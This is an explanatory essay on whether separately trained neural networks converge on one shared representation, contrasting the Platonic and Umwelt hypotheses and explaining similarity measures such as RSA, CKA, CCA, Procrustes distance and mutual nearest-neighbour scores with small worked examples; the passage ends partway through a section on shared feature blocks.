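# Do Similar Neural Network Representations Approximate One Common Target?

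## What it means to say that networks share one representation

An artificial neural network processes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it to the next. The vector produced at a given layer is the network's representation, or embedding, of the input at that layer. Researchers also use "representation" for the function that maps inputs to these vectors. The numbers result from training, in which an algorithm adjusts the network until it does well at a task such as naming the object in a picture or predicting the next word of a text.

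Researchers began comparing the representations of separately trained networks in the mid-2010s. Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) recounts that they found different networks often represent the same things in similar but far from identical ways, and that a few studies found more similarity among stronger networks than among weaker ones. One interpretation is that the networks all approximate a single representation, and do so more closely as they improve. Another is that their representations overlap only partly, because people train them on overlapping material for overlapping purposes, and that there is no single representation they all approach.

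### Four photographs and their captions

A vision model trained only on images assigns a vector to each of four photographs, which show a dog, a wolf, a cat and a jellyfish. A language model trained only on text assigns a vector to a short caption for each photograph. The two dog vectors can't be compared directly, because one may have a thousand entries and the other four thousand, and entries in the same position are unrelated.

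We can measure how similar each item is to every other item within each model, then compare those similarities across models. The usual measure is the inner product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the vision model uses only two numbers per picture and assigns (1, 0) to the dog and (0.94, 0.34) to the wolf. Their inner product is 1 × 0.94 + 0 × 0.34 = 0.94. For vectors of length 1, as here, the inner product ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The table of these similarities for all pairs of inputs is the representation's kernel. Here are two invented kernels.

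| Pair | Vision model (photographs) | Language model (captions) |
|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| dog, cat | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| wolf, cat | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| dog, jellyfish | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| wolf, jellyfish | −0.17 | 0.34 |
| cat, jellyfish | 0.34 | −0.17 |

Both kernels set the jellyfish apart from the three mammals. They differ on the dog, which is closest to the wolf in the photographs, because the two look alike, and closest to the cat in the captions, because people write about both as pets. Whether the kernels count as similar depends on how many neighbours are compared. The models disagree on every animal's single nearest neighbour but agree on every animal's two nearest.

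Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give these terms their exact form. A representation is a function *f* that maps each input to a vector, and its kernel is *K*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) = ⟨*f*(*xᵢ*), *f*(*xⱼ*)⟩, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. For images *xᵢ* with captions *yᵢ* there are two kernels:

*K*_img(*i*, *j*) = ⟨*f*_img(*xᵢ*), *f*_img(*xⱼ*)⟩ and *K*_text(*i*, *j*) = ⟨*f*_text(*yᵢ*), *f*_text(*yⱼ*)⟩.

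Because each caption belongs to one image, row *i* of both tables concerns the same thing, and one can lay the first table over the second. Alignment is a score for how well they match. (The word has nothing to do here with human values.)

Rotating all of a model's vectors together can change every entry but preserves their inner products, so two networks can have identical kernels even if their vectors have no entries in common. "The same representation" therefore means the same up to some set of permitted changes, and any claim that uses the phrase needs to state that set. A common target is one representation, defined up to the stated changes, that several networks approximate. The alternative is partial overlap, in which some networks share some structure but they do not all approximate a single representation.

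### The Platonic and the Umwelt hypotheses

Huh and colleagues hold that networks trained on different data, for different objectives and on different kinds of input are converging to "a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". They call the world's events *Z*. A camera can record an event as an image *X*, and a writer can describe it in a sentence *Y*. A model trained only on images and a model trained only on sentences therefore both learn about *Z* indirectly, and their representations should come to reflect *Z* itself as the models grow and train on more varied data. By a "statistical model" they mean a representation of the joint distribution over events, which captures which events are likely and which occur together. They call this idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know outside objects only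 by the shadows they cast on a wall.

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect networks to converge on one representation. First, fewer representations serve many tasks than serve a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer candidates. Second, a larger network can express more functions, so if one representation is best, training a larger network is more likely to come near it. This argument assumes that a single best representation exists, without establishing that it does. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which would keep two large networks from solving the same problems in needlessly different ways. Huh and colleagues propose a candidate for the endpoint, a kernel whose entries measure how much more often two events occur close together than they would by chance, but they say that other modelling assumptions would yield other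 candidates. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers still have no consensus on which "Platonic object" the networks are supposed to converge to.

Huh and colleagues' hypothesis builds on the "Anna Karenina scenario" that Bansal and colleagues described in 2021. In this scenario, named after Tolstoy's opening line about happy and unhappy families, all networks that perform well represent the world in the same way, while networks that perform poorly each do so in their own way. Huh and colleagues add the claim that the shared representation reflects a statistical model of the underlying reality. One can accept the scenario without accepting this claim. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, states the intuition behind both parts: "a sufficiently dense sampling of reality is only compatible with one geometry."

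Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, explain the same similarities differently. *Umwelt* is the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular organism perceives it. A bee, for example, sees ultraviolet light, which helps it find flowers, but does not see red. Bosch and colleagues extend the idea to artificial networks, whose *Umwelt* consists of their architecture, training data and learning objective. They hypothesise that two systems align to the extent that these constraints overlap, and so expect partial alignment, in which "some, but not all, systems share some, but not all, representations". On this view, today's networks resemble one another and the human brain because their constraints fall within a narrow, human-centred range. People took the photographs, named the categories and designed the architectures.

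Bosch and colleagues still allow that some representations may be universal. Sight, touch and echolocation can all detect a solid object in an animal's path, so perhaps every animal represents such objects. But Bosch and colleagues dispute how widespread and important such cases are, and attribute them to overlapping constraints rather than a general tendency towards an optimal model of the world.

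The two hypotheses differ most clearly in how they explain differences between models. In the dog example, under the Anna Karenina hypothesis, the disagreement between 0.94 and 0.64 is residual error, which should shrink as both models improve, and whatever remains should follow no particular pattern. Under the Umwelt hypothesis, the disagreement reflects each model's task, because a dog's appearance matters for recognizing pictures and its companionship with people matters for predicting text. Such a difference should be systematic. It should recur when the same kind of model is trained again, it should be predictable from the training conditions, and added capacity alone should not remove it.

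Bosch and colleagues also put the contrast this way, and they cite the many systematic differences between species, between people, and between networks and people as evidence for their side. That evidence counts against the Anna Karenina scenario more than against Huh and colleagues' position as a whole. Huh and colleagues concede that two models cannot reach the same representation if their inputs carry different information, and they suggest that the information the inputs share and each model's capacity limit the alignment. A short caption that leaves out the animal's shape, for example, would produce a systematic difference consistent with that limit. Systematic differences are informative when they persist in large models whose inputs carry the same information. The two sides are also not always discussing the same models. Huh and colleagues care about where ever-larger general-purpose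 models end up. Bosch and colleagues lean towards the view that differences would remain even there, but they regard the question as unhelpful for explaining existing systems.

### Five claims

"Networks converge" can mean any of several things, and You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, call the notion "underspecified" until somebody states what it is that converges. Five claims, from the most modest to the most ambitious, cover most of what people have meant:

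1. *Above-chance similarity*: two networks' representations are more alike than they would be if one shuffled the inputs, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures.
2. *A universal component*: all the networks in some population share at least one part of their representations.
3. *Rising similarity*: more capable networks are more alike than less capable ones.
4. *A common limit*: as capability grows, the networks approach one kernel.
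5. *A world model*: the kernel they approach is a model of the world that produced the data.

The Platonic hypothesis asserts all five claims. The Umwelt hypothesis includes above-chance similarity and allows for both a universal component and rising similarity among networks under similar constraints, but it rules out a common limit for all systems. The claims are listed in order of ambition, but the later ones do not always imply the earlier ones. For instance, average similarity can rise while nothing is common to every network. Evidence for one claim is also not, by itself, evidence for the next.

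A high similarity score, even one above chance, is poor evidence by itself of anything learned. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that greater depth or width can raise similarity scores for reasons unrelated to content. After they corrected for this, agreement about which inputs are neighbours remained, but most of the convergence in measures of the whole kernel disappeared. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random, untrained weights resemble each other more than trained ones do, and attributes much of the resemblance to common architecture. Training might remove one kind of similarity and create another, so this result does not show that trained models resemble each other for the same reason untrained ones do.

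Similarity between every pair of networks also doesn't imply that all of them share a component. For example, networks A and B might share a representation of shape, B and C one of colour, and A and C one of texture. Each pair would then be more similar than chance, even though no component is common to all three.

Networks can share a universal component without becoming more similar. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) broke down the object similarities of 162 vision models into a small set of dimensions and estimated how often each one reappears in other models. Some dimensions were universal and others were specific to particular models, but neither model size nor performance explained why the universal ones emerge. Good and mediocre models may therefore share the same universal dimensions.

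Most of the dispute is over whether rising similarity means that networks are approaching a common limit. Similarity may rise for a while and then level off. Huh and colleagues found that better language models align better with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 on a scale that ends at 1. With further improvement, the score could climb to 1 or level off at 0.2. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or real difference.

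The other gap is that a rising score shows more agreement on neighbours, but not necessarily on distances. Their score counts shared neighbours, and stretching all the distances in a kernel while keeping their order doesn't change anybody's neighbours. You and colleagues separated which items are related from how far apart they are, and found that agreement on the former rises with capability while agreement on exact distances rises much less. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, formally order tests of alignment by strength. One test is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The Platonic claim, agreement on all distances, is at the top of that ordering, and the neighbour overlap that Huh and colleagues offer as evidence is near the bottom. Shi and colleagues do not infer that the claim is false. They think that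 the correction for chance may itself have erased some real trends, and that convergence of the whole kernel remains an open question.

A proof could support a common limit without relying on any trend. LeCun (2026) reports such a theorem in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* for networks that learn by predicting one view's representation from another's. Networks trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a single rotation, provided that each training pair consists of two observations of the same scene. Ordinary language models do not meet this condition because their training pairs are parts of a single document.

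Even if the networks do approach one kernel, it may not be a model of the world. If they all trained on the same dataset, the stronger ones may have picked up the same quirks from it. Convergence across different datasets is better evidence, as Quanta Magazine explains, and convergence between images and text is better still. But the choice of test material can favour agreement. The computer scientist Alexei Efros, who advised three of the four people who wrote the Platonic paper and thinks they are wrong, told the magazine that the Wikipedia images and captions used in its test carry very similar information by design, whereas much of what we meet in the world is hard to translate from one to the other. Landau and Keren (2026) make a more basic objection in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, that matching kernels do not settle what either kernel is about. They think the evidence fits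 the weaker claim that large-scale training produces "similar useful structures".

### When the same evidence fits both readings

Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or more incompatible claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses a shopping example. If somebody spent $10 on apples at $1 and oranges at $2, we know that they did not buy six oranges, but they may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, similarity scores that rise but stay well below their maximum rule out unrelated representations, but fit both slow progress towards a common target and a growing but bounded overlap. Underdetermination also arises because nobody tests a hypothesis alone. When a score fails to rise, a defender of the common target can blame the layer, the measure or the choice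 of images instead of the hypothesis. Underdetermination is temporary if better evidence could settle the question, and permanent if none could. It looks largely temporary for the choice between a common limit and partial overlap, since researchers can train networks under deliberately different constraints and see whether they still align. It is less clear that more measurements could settle whether a shared kernel amounts to a model of the world.

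### Whether a map of one network holds for another

Whether networks share features matters in practice for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside networks. Researchers in this field work out which features a network computes, a feature being something like a neuron, or a combination of neurons, that responds to curves or to floppy ears. The work is slow, and companies replace their models every few months. If the same features form in every network, Olah and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In*, researchers could draw up a "periodic table of visual features" once and use it everywhere. If mostly different ones form, researchers would have to study a few important models one at a time and hope that these stop changing. *Zoom In* also allows for intermediate cases, where some lessons transfer and others do not. Olah and colleagues had found curve detectors in four families of vision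 network and suspected that features are universal, but they called their evidence anecdotal. Two different features, such as a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies, may also respond to nearly the same pictures, as *Zoom In* warns, so a similarity score could miss the difference.

Each of the five claims would justify a different amount of reuse. If networks share a universal component, researchers could reuse the part of the map that covers it, once someone has shown which part that is. A common limit would justify reusing more, at least for models close to it. Above-chance similarity justifies only testing whether the map carries over, and such tests have had mixed results. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (2026) finds that a few hundred features shared by two vision models are enough to recover 89–98% of the classification accuracy of the full circuits (the sets of connected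 features that perform the task) in both. *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (2026) examines how language models compare numbers. Qwen models of different sizes use much the same circuit, in which a few attention heads write the relevant signal. In other families, the information appears much earlier and is spread over many components. A researcher who had mapped the circuit in one Qwen model could therefore expect to find it in another Qwen model, but not in those other families.

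Even when a representation carries over from one model to another, it may need to be transformed first. *Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaced a single internal state of one language model with a state from another. After a rotation and a change of scale, fitted separately for each pair of models, the transplanted state produced the intended answer in a median of 41% of cases, compared with 55% for a state from the receiving model itself.

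## What similarity measures compare and what they ignore

The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If we swap two of them, along with their connections, the network's outputs stay the same but the vectors at that layer change. A useful measure of similarity has to ignore that change and probably some others, and researchers disagree about which others. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) calls measuring similarity an "ill-defined problem" because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a score should reflect. Five measures matter most for the question of a common target.

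### Representational similarity analysis

Neuroscientists ran into the problem when they tried to test computer models against brain recordings. A direct comparison requires somebody to decide which unit of the model corresponds to which recorded neuron, or to which voxel, the small block of tissue whose activity a brain scanner measures. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, offered a method that avoids this decision. Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, has three steps:

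1. Present the same inputs to both systems and record each system's response to each input as a vector.
2. Within each system, compute how dissimilar the responses to every pair of inputs are, for instance as the distance between the two vectors. The result is a table with one row and one column per input.
3. Correlate the two tables. The traditional choice is Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces each entry by its rank from smallest to largest and then correlates the ranks. It equals 1 when both tables put all pairs in the same order.

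The second step removes individual neurons from the comparison. The table's rows and columns stand for inputs, which the two systems share, so a table from a hundred neurons is the same size as one from four thousand artificial units. The review *Representational maps in the brain* describes an influential application in which humans and monkeys saw images of animate and inanimate objects. The researchers compared tables from human brain scans with tables from recordings of single neurons in monkeys, both for the inferior temporal cortex, a region that processes what we see.

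The idea behind RSA predates the method. *Representation is Representation of Similarities* (Edelman, 1996) argued that a visual system can represent shapes faithfully by preserving the similarities among them. Edelman took this idea from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who called it second-order isomorphism in 1968. If a square is more like a rectangle than like a star, then the representation of the square is closer to that of the rectangle. A first-order isomorphism would instead require each representation to resemble its object, so that something square in the head stood for a square. Edelman was comparing representations with the world, but RSA usually compares two representations with each other, so two networks can agree closely even when both get the similarities among the objects wrong.

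RSA ignores the role of the individual neuron. Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021), in *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, show that populations of neurons with quite different response curves can produce the same table of distances. In their example, each neuron initially prefers edges at one orientation. Shifting and rotating all the response patterns together changes how the individual neurons respond but leaves every distance the same. A researcher therefore can't use RSA to find out whether two networks both contain curve detectors, which is what Olah and colleagues wanted to know.

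### Four more measures

The other measures need some notation. Let *X* be a table with one row for each of *m* inputs and one column for each neuron of the first network, and let *Y* be the corresponding table for the second network. Before comparing the tables, we subtract each column's mean from its entries. We write ‖*X*‖ for the size of *X*, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and *X*ᵀ for *X* with its rows and columns exchanged.

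**Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA)** compares the two networks' kernels, *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ. It treats each kernel as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the lists:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

The score is 1 when one kernel is a multiple of the other, and 0 when no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other.

**Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for the weighted sum of the first network's neurons and the weighted sum of the second's that correlate most strongly across the inputs. Their correlation is ρ₁. It then looks for the next best pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on until it has used up the *p* dimensions of the narrower network. One common score is the mean of the squares:

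CCA(*X*, *Y*) = (ρ₁² + ρ₂² + … + ρₚ²) / *p*

**Procrustes distance** rotates (and if necessary reflects) one cloud of points until it lies as close as possible to the other, and measures the gap that remains:

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖, over all rotations and reflections *Q*

A distance of 0 means a perfect match. If the networks differ in width, zeros can fill up the missing columns.

**The mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour score** lists, for each input *i*, its *k* nearest neighbours in each network, *N*_X(*i*) and *N*_Y(*i*), and averages the share they have in common:

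*s* = (1/*mk*) Σᵢ |*N*_X(*i*) ∩ *N*_Y(*i*)|

Huh and colleagues used this score to support the Platonic hypothesis. They report that they first tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend of alignment even between models of the same modality. They decided its definition of alignment was too strict for their needs.

A change that leaves a measure's score untouched is called an invariance of that measure. All five measures, as set out here, ignore a shift of every vector by the same amount. They differ on the following changes:

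| Measure | Rotation, or reordering of neurons | Uniform change of scale | Any invertible linear map | Any change of distances that keeps their order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation) | ignores | ignores | registers | ignores |
| Linear CKA | ignores | ignores | registers | registers |
| CCA | ignores | ignores | ignores | registers |
| Procrustes distance | ignores | registers, unless one first scales both clouds to the same size | registers | registers |
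| Mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour | ignores | ignores | registers | ignores |

An invertible linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others, as long as it flattens none of them completely. CKA and CCA differ mainly in whether they ignore such maps. The argument for ignoring them is that the next layer starts with a linear map, so if we stretch a representation, we can change that layer's weights to compensate and keep the output exactly the same.

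Kornblith and colleagues think this goes too far, for two reasons. The first is that training is sensitive to scale. The simplest networks learn first along the directions in which the data vary most, and networks that start from different random weights end up with similar high-variance directions. CCA weights high- and low-variance directions equally, so it gives the same score to a pair of networks that match only in their high-variance directions as to a pair that match only in their low-variance ones.

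The second reason is a theorem about layers with at least as many neurons as there are test inputs. If such a layer's activation vectors for those inputs are linearly independent, any measure unaffected by all invertible linear maps gives the same result whatever the vectors are. With 1,000 photographs and layers of 4,096 neurons, nearly any two layers would get a perfect CCA score, even untrained ones.

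Kornblith and colleagues also tested whether similarity measures could match corresponding layers across networks. They trained ten image classifiers of identical design from different random starting weights, then looked for the layer in one network most similar to each layer in another. A match was correct if both layers were at the same depth. Linear CKA was correct 99.3% of the time and the mean squared CCA score 10.6% of the time. On transformers, the architecture behind current language models, every measure they tried did reasonably well, and this version of CCA was among the best. The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most alike. That is hard to dispute for networks of the same design, but the test can't show which measure to trust when comparing a vision model with a language model, where the correct match is unknown.

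### Four animals and three copies

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Suppose a network with two neurons represents a dog as (3, 1), a wolf as (3, −1), a goldfish as (−3, 1) and a shark as (−3, −1). The first number separates mammals from fish, and the second separates pets from wild animals. The points form a rectangle three times as wide as it is high. Now make three copies:

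- The *rotated* copy turns the rectangle by 90 degrees, so that the dog becomes (−1, 3).
- The *squeezed* copy shrinks the first number from 3 to 1.2 and leaves the second alone, so that the dog becomes (1.2, 1).
- The *stretched* copy multiplies the second number by 6, so that the dog becomes (3, 6).

These are the distances between the animals:

| Pair | Original | Rotated | Squeezed | Stretched |
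|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf, goldfish–shark | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.0 |
| dog–goldfish, wolf–shark | 6.0 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 6.0 |
| dog–shark, wolf–goldfish | 6.3 | 6.3 | 3.1 | 13.4 |

The measures then compare each copy with the original:

| Measure | Rotated | Squeezed | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (rank correlation) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, *k* = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
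| CCA | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear CKA | 1 | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes distance (0 is a perfect match) | 0 | 3.6 | 10 |

Every measure scores the rotated copy as identical to the original. In the squeezed copy, each animal keeps its nearest neighbour and the distances keep their order, so RSA and the nearest-neighbour score do not change. CKA and Procrustes distance do change, because the dog was three times as far from the goldfish as from the wolf and is now almost equally far from both. In the stretched copy, the dog's nearest neighbour changes from the wolf to the goldfish, and the representation now groups animals by whether people keep them. CCA still gives this copy a perfect score, because a linear map turns one version into the other.

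Whether the squeezed copy is "the same representation" as the original therefore depends on which changes are allowed. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines similarity relative to a chosen set of allowed transformations. Two representations are equivalent if an allowed transformation turns one into the other. Otherwise, their distance is the gap that remains after the allowed transformation that brings them closest. The set must be a group, which means that it also contains the inverse of each transformation and the combination of any two, and the transformations must preserve distances.

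Each set of allowed transformations gives a different measure. If only reorderings of the neurons are allowed, the neurons of the two networks have to match one to one. Allowing all rotations and reflections gives Procrustes distance. Rescaling each representation so that it varies equally in every direction, and then allowing rotations, gives a close relative of CCA. The choice can reverse which of two copies is nearer to the original. Under Procrustes distance, the rotated copy is 0 away and the squeezed copy is 3.6 away. If only reorderings are allowed, the squeezed copy is still 3.6 away, but the rotated copy is 4 away, because swapping its two neurons leaves one of them with the wrong sign.

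The claim that networks approach a common target means something different under each measure. Under CCA, the target would be a set of facts that a linear map can extract, however prominent each one is. Under CKA it would be a kernel up to a change of scale, under RSA a ranking of all pairs of inputs from most to least similar, and under the nearest-neighbour score a list of each input's nearest neighbours. A shared kernel guarantees a shared ranking, and a shared ranking guarantees shared neighbours, but not the reverse. Shi and colleagues arrange tests by strength and place the order of each input's neighbours between the full ranking and the neighbour sets.

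A stricter measure isn't always better. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) gives reasons to ignore differences among large distances. Once a system can tell two inputs apart perfectly, moving them further apart adds nothing. Large distances are also less constrained than small ones. Lin and Kriegeskorte compare a representation to a storage room, where related things have to go together but unrelated things can go almost anywhere else. Different networks might therefore group the same things together but arrange the groups differently, depending on their random starting weights. On this view, squeezing the large distances loses little of importance. Lin and Kriegeskorte also warn that ignoring distances may erase a real difference between systems that do different jobs. In simulations and brain scans, they found that measures emphasizing neighbourhoods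 were robust to noise and individual variation, and still good at telling one brain region or network layer from another. This shows that neighbourhoods are useful for identifying a layer, but not that the discarded distances are meaningless.

### What a score implies about decodable information

One way to interpret a similarity score in practical terms is by what another system could extract from the two representations. The simplest extraction is a linear readout, a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, much like what a neuron in the next layer computes before it applies any nonlinear step. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that CKA and CCA both measure how well such readouts agree on average.

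Their argument begins with a target *z*, a list with one number for each input, such as +1 for mammals and −1 for fish. For the first network, one chooses the weights *w* that maximize

(1/*m*) *z*ᵀ*Xw* − ½ *w*ᵀ*Gw*

The first term rewards a readout *Xw* that matches the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on *G*. The comparison takes the inner product of the two networks' best readouts and averages it over many random targets. If a target's values for different inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, this average is the inner product of the two kernels, after an adjustment that depends on the penalty. Dividing by each network's similarity to itself gives a number between 0 and 1. This number is linear CKA if the penalty is on the size of the weights, and the mean squared CCA score if the penalty is on the variance of the readout.

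The animal example shows why CKA and CCA give different scores. With a penalty on weights, the original network's readout for "mammal or fish" has strength 9, the square of 3, and its readout for "pet or wild" has strength 1. In the squeezed copy, the strengths are 1.44 and 1. CKA is the cosine of the angle between (9, 1) and (1.44, 1), which is 0.88. For the stretched copy, with strengths 9 and 36, the cosine is 0.35. With CCA's penalty, both readouts have full strength in every version, so the score is always 1. A linear readout can recover each fact without error from either network, so the CKA score of 0.35 reflects a difference in how prominent the facts are, not in which facts are available.

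Harvey and colleagues also connect readouts to Procrustes distance, but less tightly. After suitable normalization, a small Procrustes distance guarantees that the two networks' readouts are close on average. The converse holds only if the kernels differ along few dimensions. When the difference is spread over many, the readouts can be close on average although the Procrustes distance is large. For kernels scaled to the same total size, with diagonals that sum to 1, they prove

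*P*⁴/*R* ≤ *D*² ≤ (4*P*² − *P*⁴)/*R*

where *P* is the Procrustes distance, *D*² is the average squared gap between the readouts, and *R* is an effective count of the dimensions along which the kernels differ. As *R* grows, the same Procrustes distance goes with a smaller and smaller gap.

These results make the scores easier to interpret, but the average covers far more tasks than anyone cares about. Random targets include arbitrary sortings of the inputs, and the formula gives "mammal or fish" no more weight than labels assigned by coin flips. Two networks with a high average can still agree poorly on a task that matters. Harvey and colleagues note that one could instead look for the target on which two networks agree most or least, and they give a formula for both. They also suggest fixing a few targets that matter for the systems being studied.

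A readout may also extract information that the network itself doesn't use. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, call a response sensitive to a feature if it carries information about that feature, and functional if later processing uses the information. They imagine recording from the brain of someone deciding whether to eat an apple. Activity that tracks ripeness might spill over into an area that plays no part in the decision. A readout from that area would reveal how ripe the apple is, even though the brain doesn't use the information there. Similarly, two networks could both separate pets from wild animals while only one of them uses the distinction. Harvey and colleagues accept that decodability may be an imperfect proxy for function, and cite recurrent networks that solve the same task in similar ways with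 different geometry. Experiments on networks whose computation is known confirm that RSA can overstate or understate how similar their computations are.

### The choice of inputs and the meaning of a middling score

Every measure here compares responses to a particular set of inputs, and the choice of inputs can affect the score as much as the networks do. In the example, every animal had a different nearest neighbour in the original and the stretched copy, so the score was 0. If the goldfish is removed, the wolf is the nearest neighbour of both the dog and the shark in both versions. Only the wolf's nearest neighbour still differs, so the score rises to 0.67 even though neither network has changed.

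A test set can also make two features indistinguishable. Pohl and colleagues point out that if all the red apples in an experiment are ripe and all the green ones unripe, a response to colour will look like a response to ripeness. Including ripe green apples makes it possible to tell the two responses apart. Similarly, if every fish in a set of photographs is against blue water, a network that responds to blue and one that responds to fins can produce much the same table of similarities.

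Similarity scores also depend on the number of inputs. Williams and colleagues found that the more transformations a measure allows, the more inputs it needs before the result settles, since a flexible fit can match two small samples by accident. One rotation-invariant distance between image classifiers was still rising at 10,000 images, their entire test set. The nearest-neighbour score depends on the number of inputs for a different reason. If *k* stays at 10 while the collection grows from a thousand pictures to a million, the ten nearest neighbours become much closer to the input, so the score tests agreement on finer distinctions, as Shi and colleagues explain. Raising *k* while the collection stays the same size makes the test easier. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) notes that the score trivially approaches 1 as *k* approaches the size of the collection. In the example with four animals,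 raising *k* from 1 to 2 takes the stretched copy's score from 0 to 1.

These dependencies, like the inflation by width and depth, make a middling score hard to interpret. The top score that Huh and colleagues found, 0.16, looks low on a scale from 0 to 1 but is about sixteen times what chance would give, because they counted ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs and two random sets of ten would share about 1% of their members. We can't tell from either comparison how much of each representation the other shares. The usable range of a scale may also be much narrower than 0 to 1. Squeezing the rectangle of animals to a square, just short of the point where nearest neighbours change, lowers CKA only to 0.78. A score of 0.8 is therefore close to the lowest possible for squeezed copies of this kind, though it might be remarkably high for two unrelated networks.

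Researchers often only rank similarities, saying that networks A and B are more alike than A and C. This is safer, provided that the measure and the inputs stay the same, but it isn't enough for a survey of hundreds of networks. To group networks or place them on a map, researchers would like two networks that are close to a third to be fairly close to each other as well. Distances that satisfy the triangle inequality have this property, but Williams and colleagues showed that the usual forms of RSA, CKA and CCA don't always satisfy it. When they compared 48 regions of the mouse brain by RSA, 14 of the 1,128 pairs violated the inequality at least once. With a dissimilarity score based on CCA, about 10% of 100,000 sampled pairs of artificial networks did. CCA is simple to fix, because the angle whose cosine is the mean correlation is a proper distance. Even a proper distance has no natural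 unit. For example, the distance of 3.6 between the original rectangle and its squeezed copy would become 36 if both networks produced numbers ten times as large.

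## Why pairwise similarity does not establish a common target

Surveys of trained networks usually score the similarity of every pair of networks. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) uses such scores to sort vision models into clusters. When it combines several measures, all the models trained without human labels end up in one cluster, whatever their architecture. Even perfectly accurate pair scores can't establish that all the members of a cluster have some one thing in common, because quite different arrangements of shared features can produce the same scores.

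### Networks built from blocks

Hypothetical networks with known parts show why pairwise similarity does not establish a common target. Suppose the inputs are pictures of single objects that vary in colour, shape, texture and size, and that every combination appears equally often. Features that represent colour are then uncorrelated with features that represent shape. We call the features that represent one property a block, and assume that every block's kernel has size 1.

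A network's kernel is the sum of its blocks' kernels, because an inner product adds up over features. The kernels of two different blocks are at right angles, because their features are uncorrelated. A network with *p* blocks therefore has a kernel of length √*p*, and CKA, the cosine between two centered kernels, reduces to counting:

CKA = *s* / √(*pq*)

where *p* and *q* are the numbers of blocks in the two networks and *s* is the number they share.

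Let network A represent only colour, B both colour and shape, and C only shape. A and B share only colour, so their CKA is 1/√(1 × 2) ≈ 0.71. B and C share only shape, and their CKA is also 0.71. A and C share neither, so their CKA is 0.

Similarity is not transitive, even though exact sameness is. Trained networks never match exactly, so any test of whether they agree needs a tolerance, as Shi and colleagues point out. Differences that each fall within the tolerance can add up to one that exceeds it.

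Converting the scores to angles shows how dissimilar two networks can be when both resemble a third. *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses the angle whose cosine is CKA, a distance it credits to Williams and colleagues. This angle satisfies the triangle inequality, so A and C, which are each 45 degrees from B, can be at most 90 degrees apart, and they are 90 degrees apart. In general, two networks that each score *r* with a third must score at least 2*r*² − 1 with each other. This minimum is about 0 when *r* is 0.71, 0.62 when *r* is 0.9, and 0.96 when *r* is 0.99.

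### Two arrangements with the same scores

Here are two ways to give three networks two blocks each:

| Network | One block common to all | A different block for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| A | shape, colour | shape, texture |
| B | shape, texture | shape, colour |
| C | shape, size | colour, texture |

In both arrangements, each pair of networks shares one block out of two, so every pair scores 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5, but only the first arrangement has a block common to all three networks. No one could tell from the scores alone which arrangement produced them, however precisely they were measured.

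The nearest-neighbour score has the same problem. Suppose there are three groups of five pictures. For one other picture, network A's ten nearest neighbours are groups 1 and 2, B's are groups 2 and 3, and C's are groups 3 and 1. Each pair of networks shares five of ten neighbours, yet no picture is on all three lists. The pairwise scores would be the same if all three lists shared the same five pictures.

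Bosch and colleagues illustrate a similar ambiguity for whole populations by plotting the same simulated systems twice. In one plot, they mark a single cluster of systems that have reached the optimum and treat the rest as noise. In the other, they mark several clusters, each suited to its own constraints.

### What all networks share and what each partly captures

The second arrangement belongs to a larger family. Take *n* blocks and *n* networks, and leave a different block out of each network. Every network then has *n* − 1 blocks and every pair shares *n* − 2, so

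CKA = (*n* − 2) / (*n* − 1)

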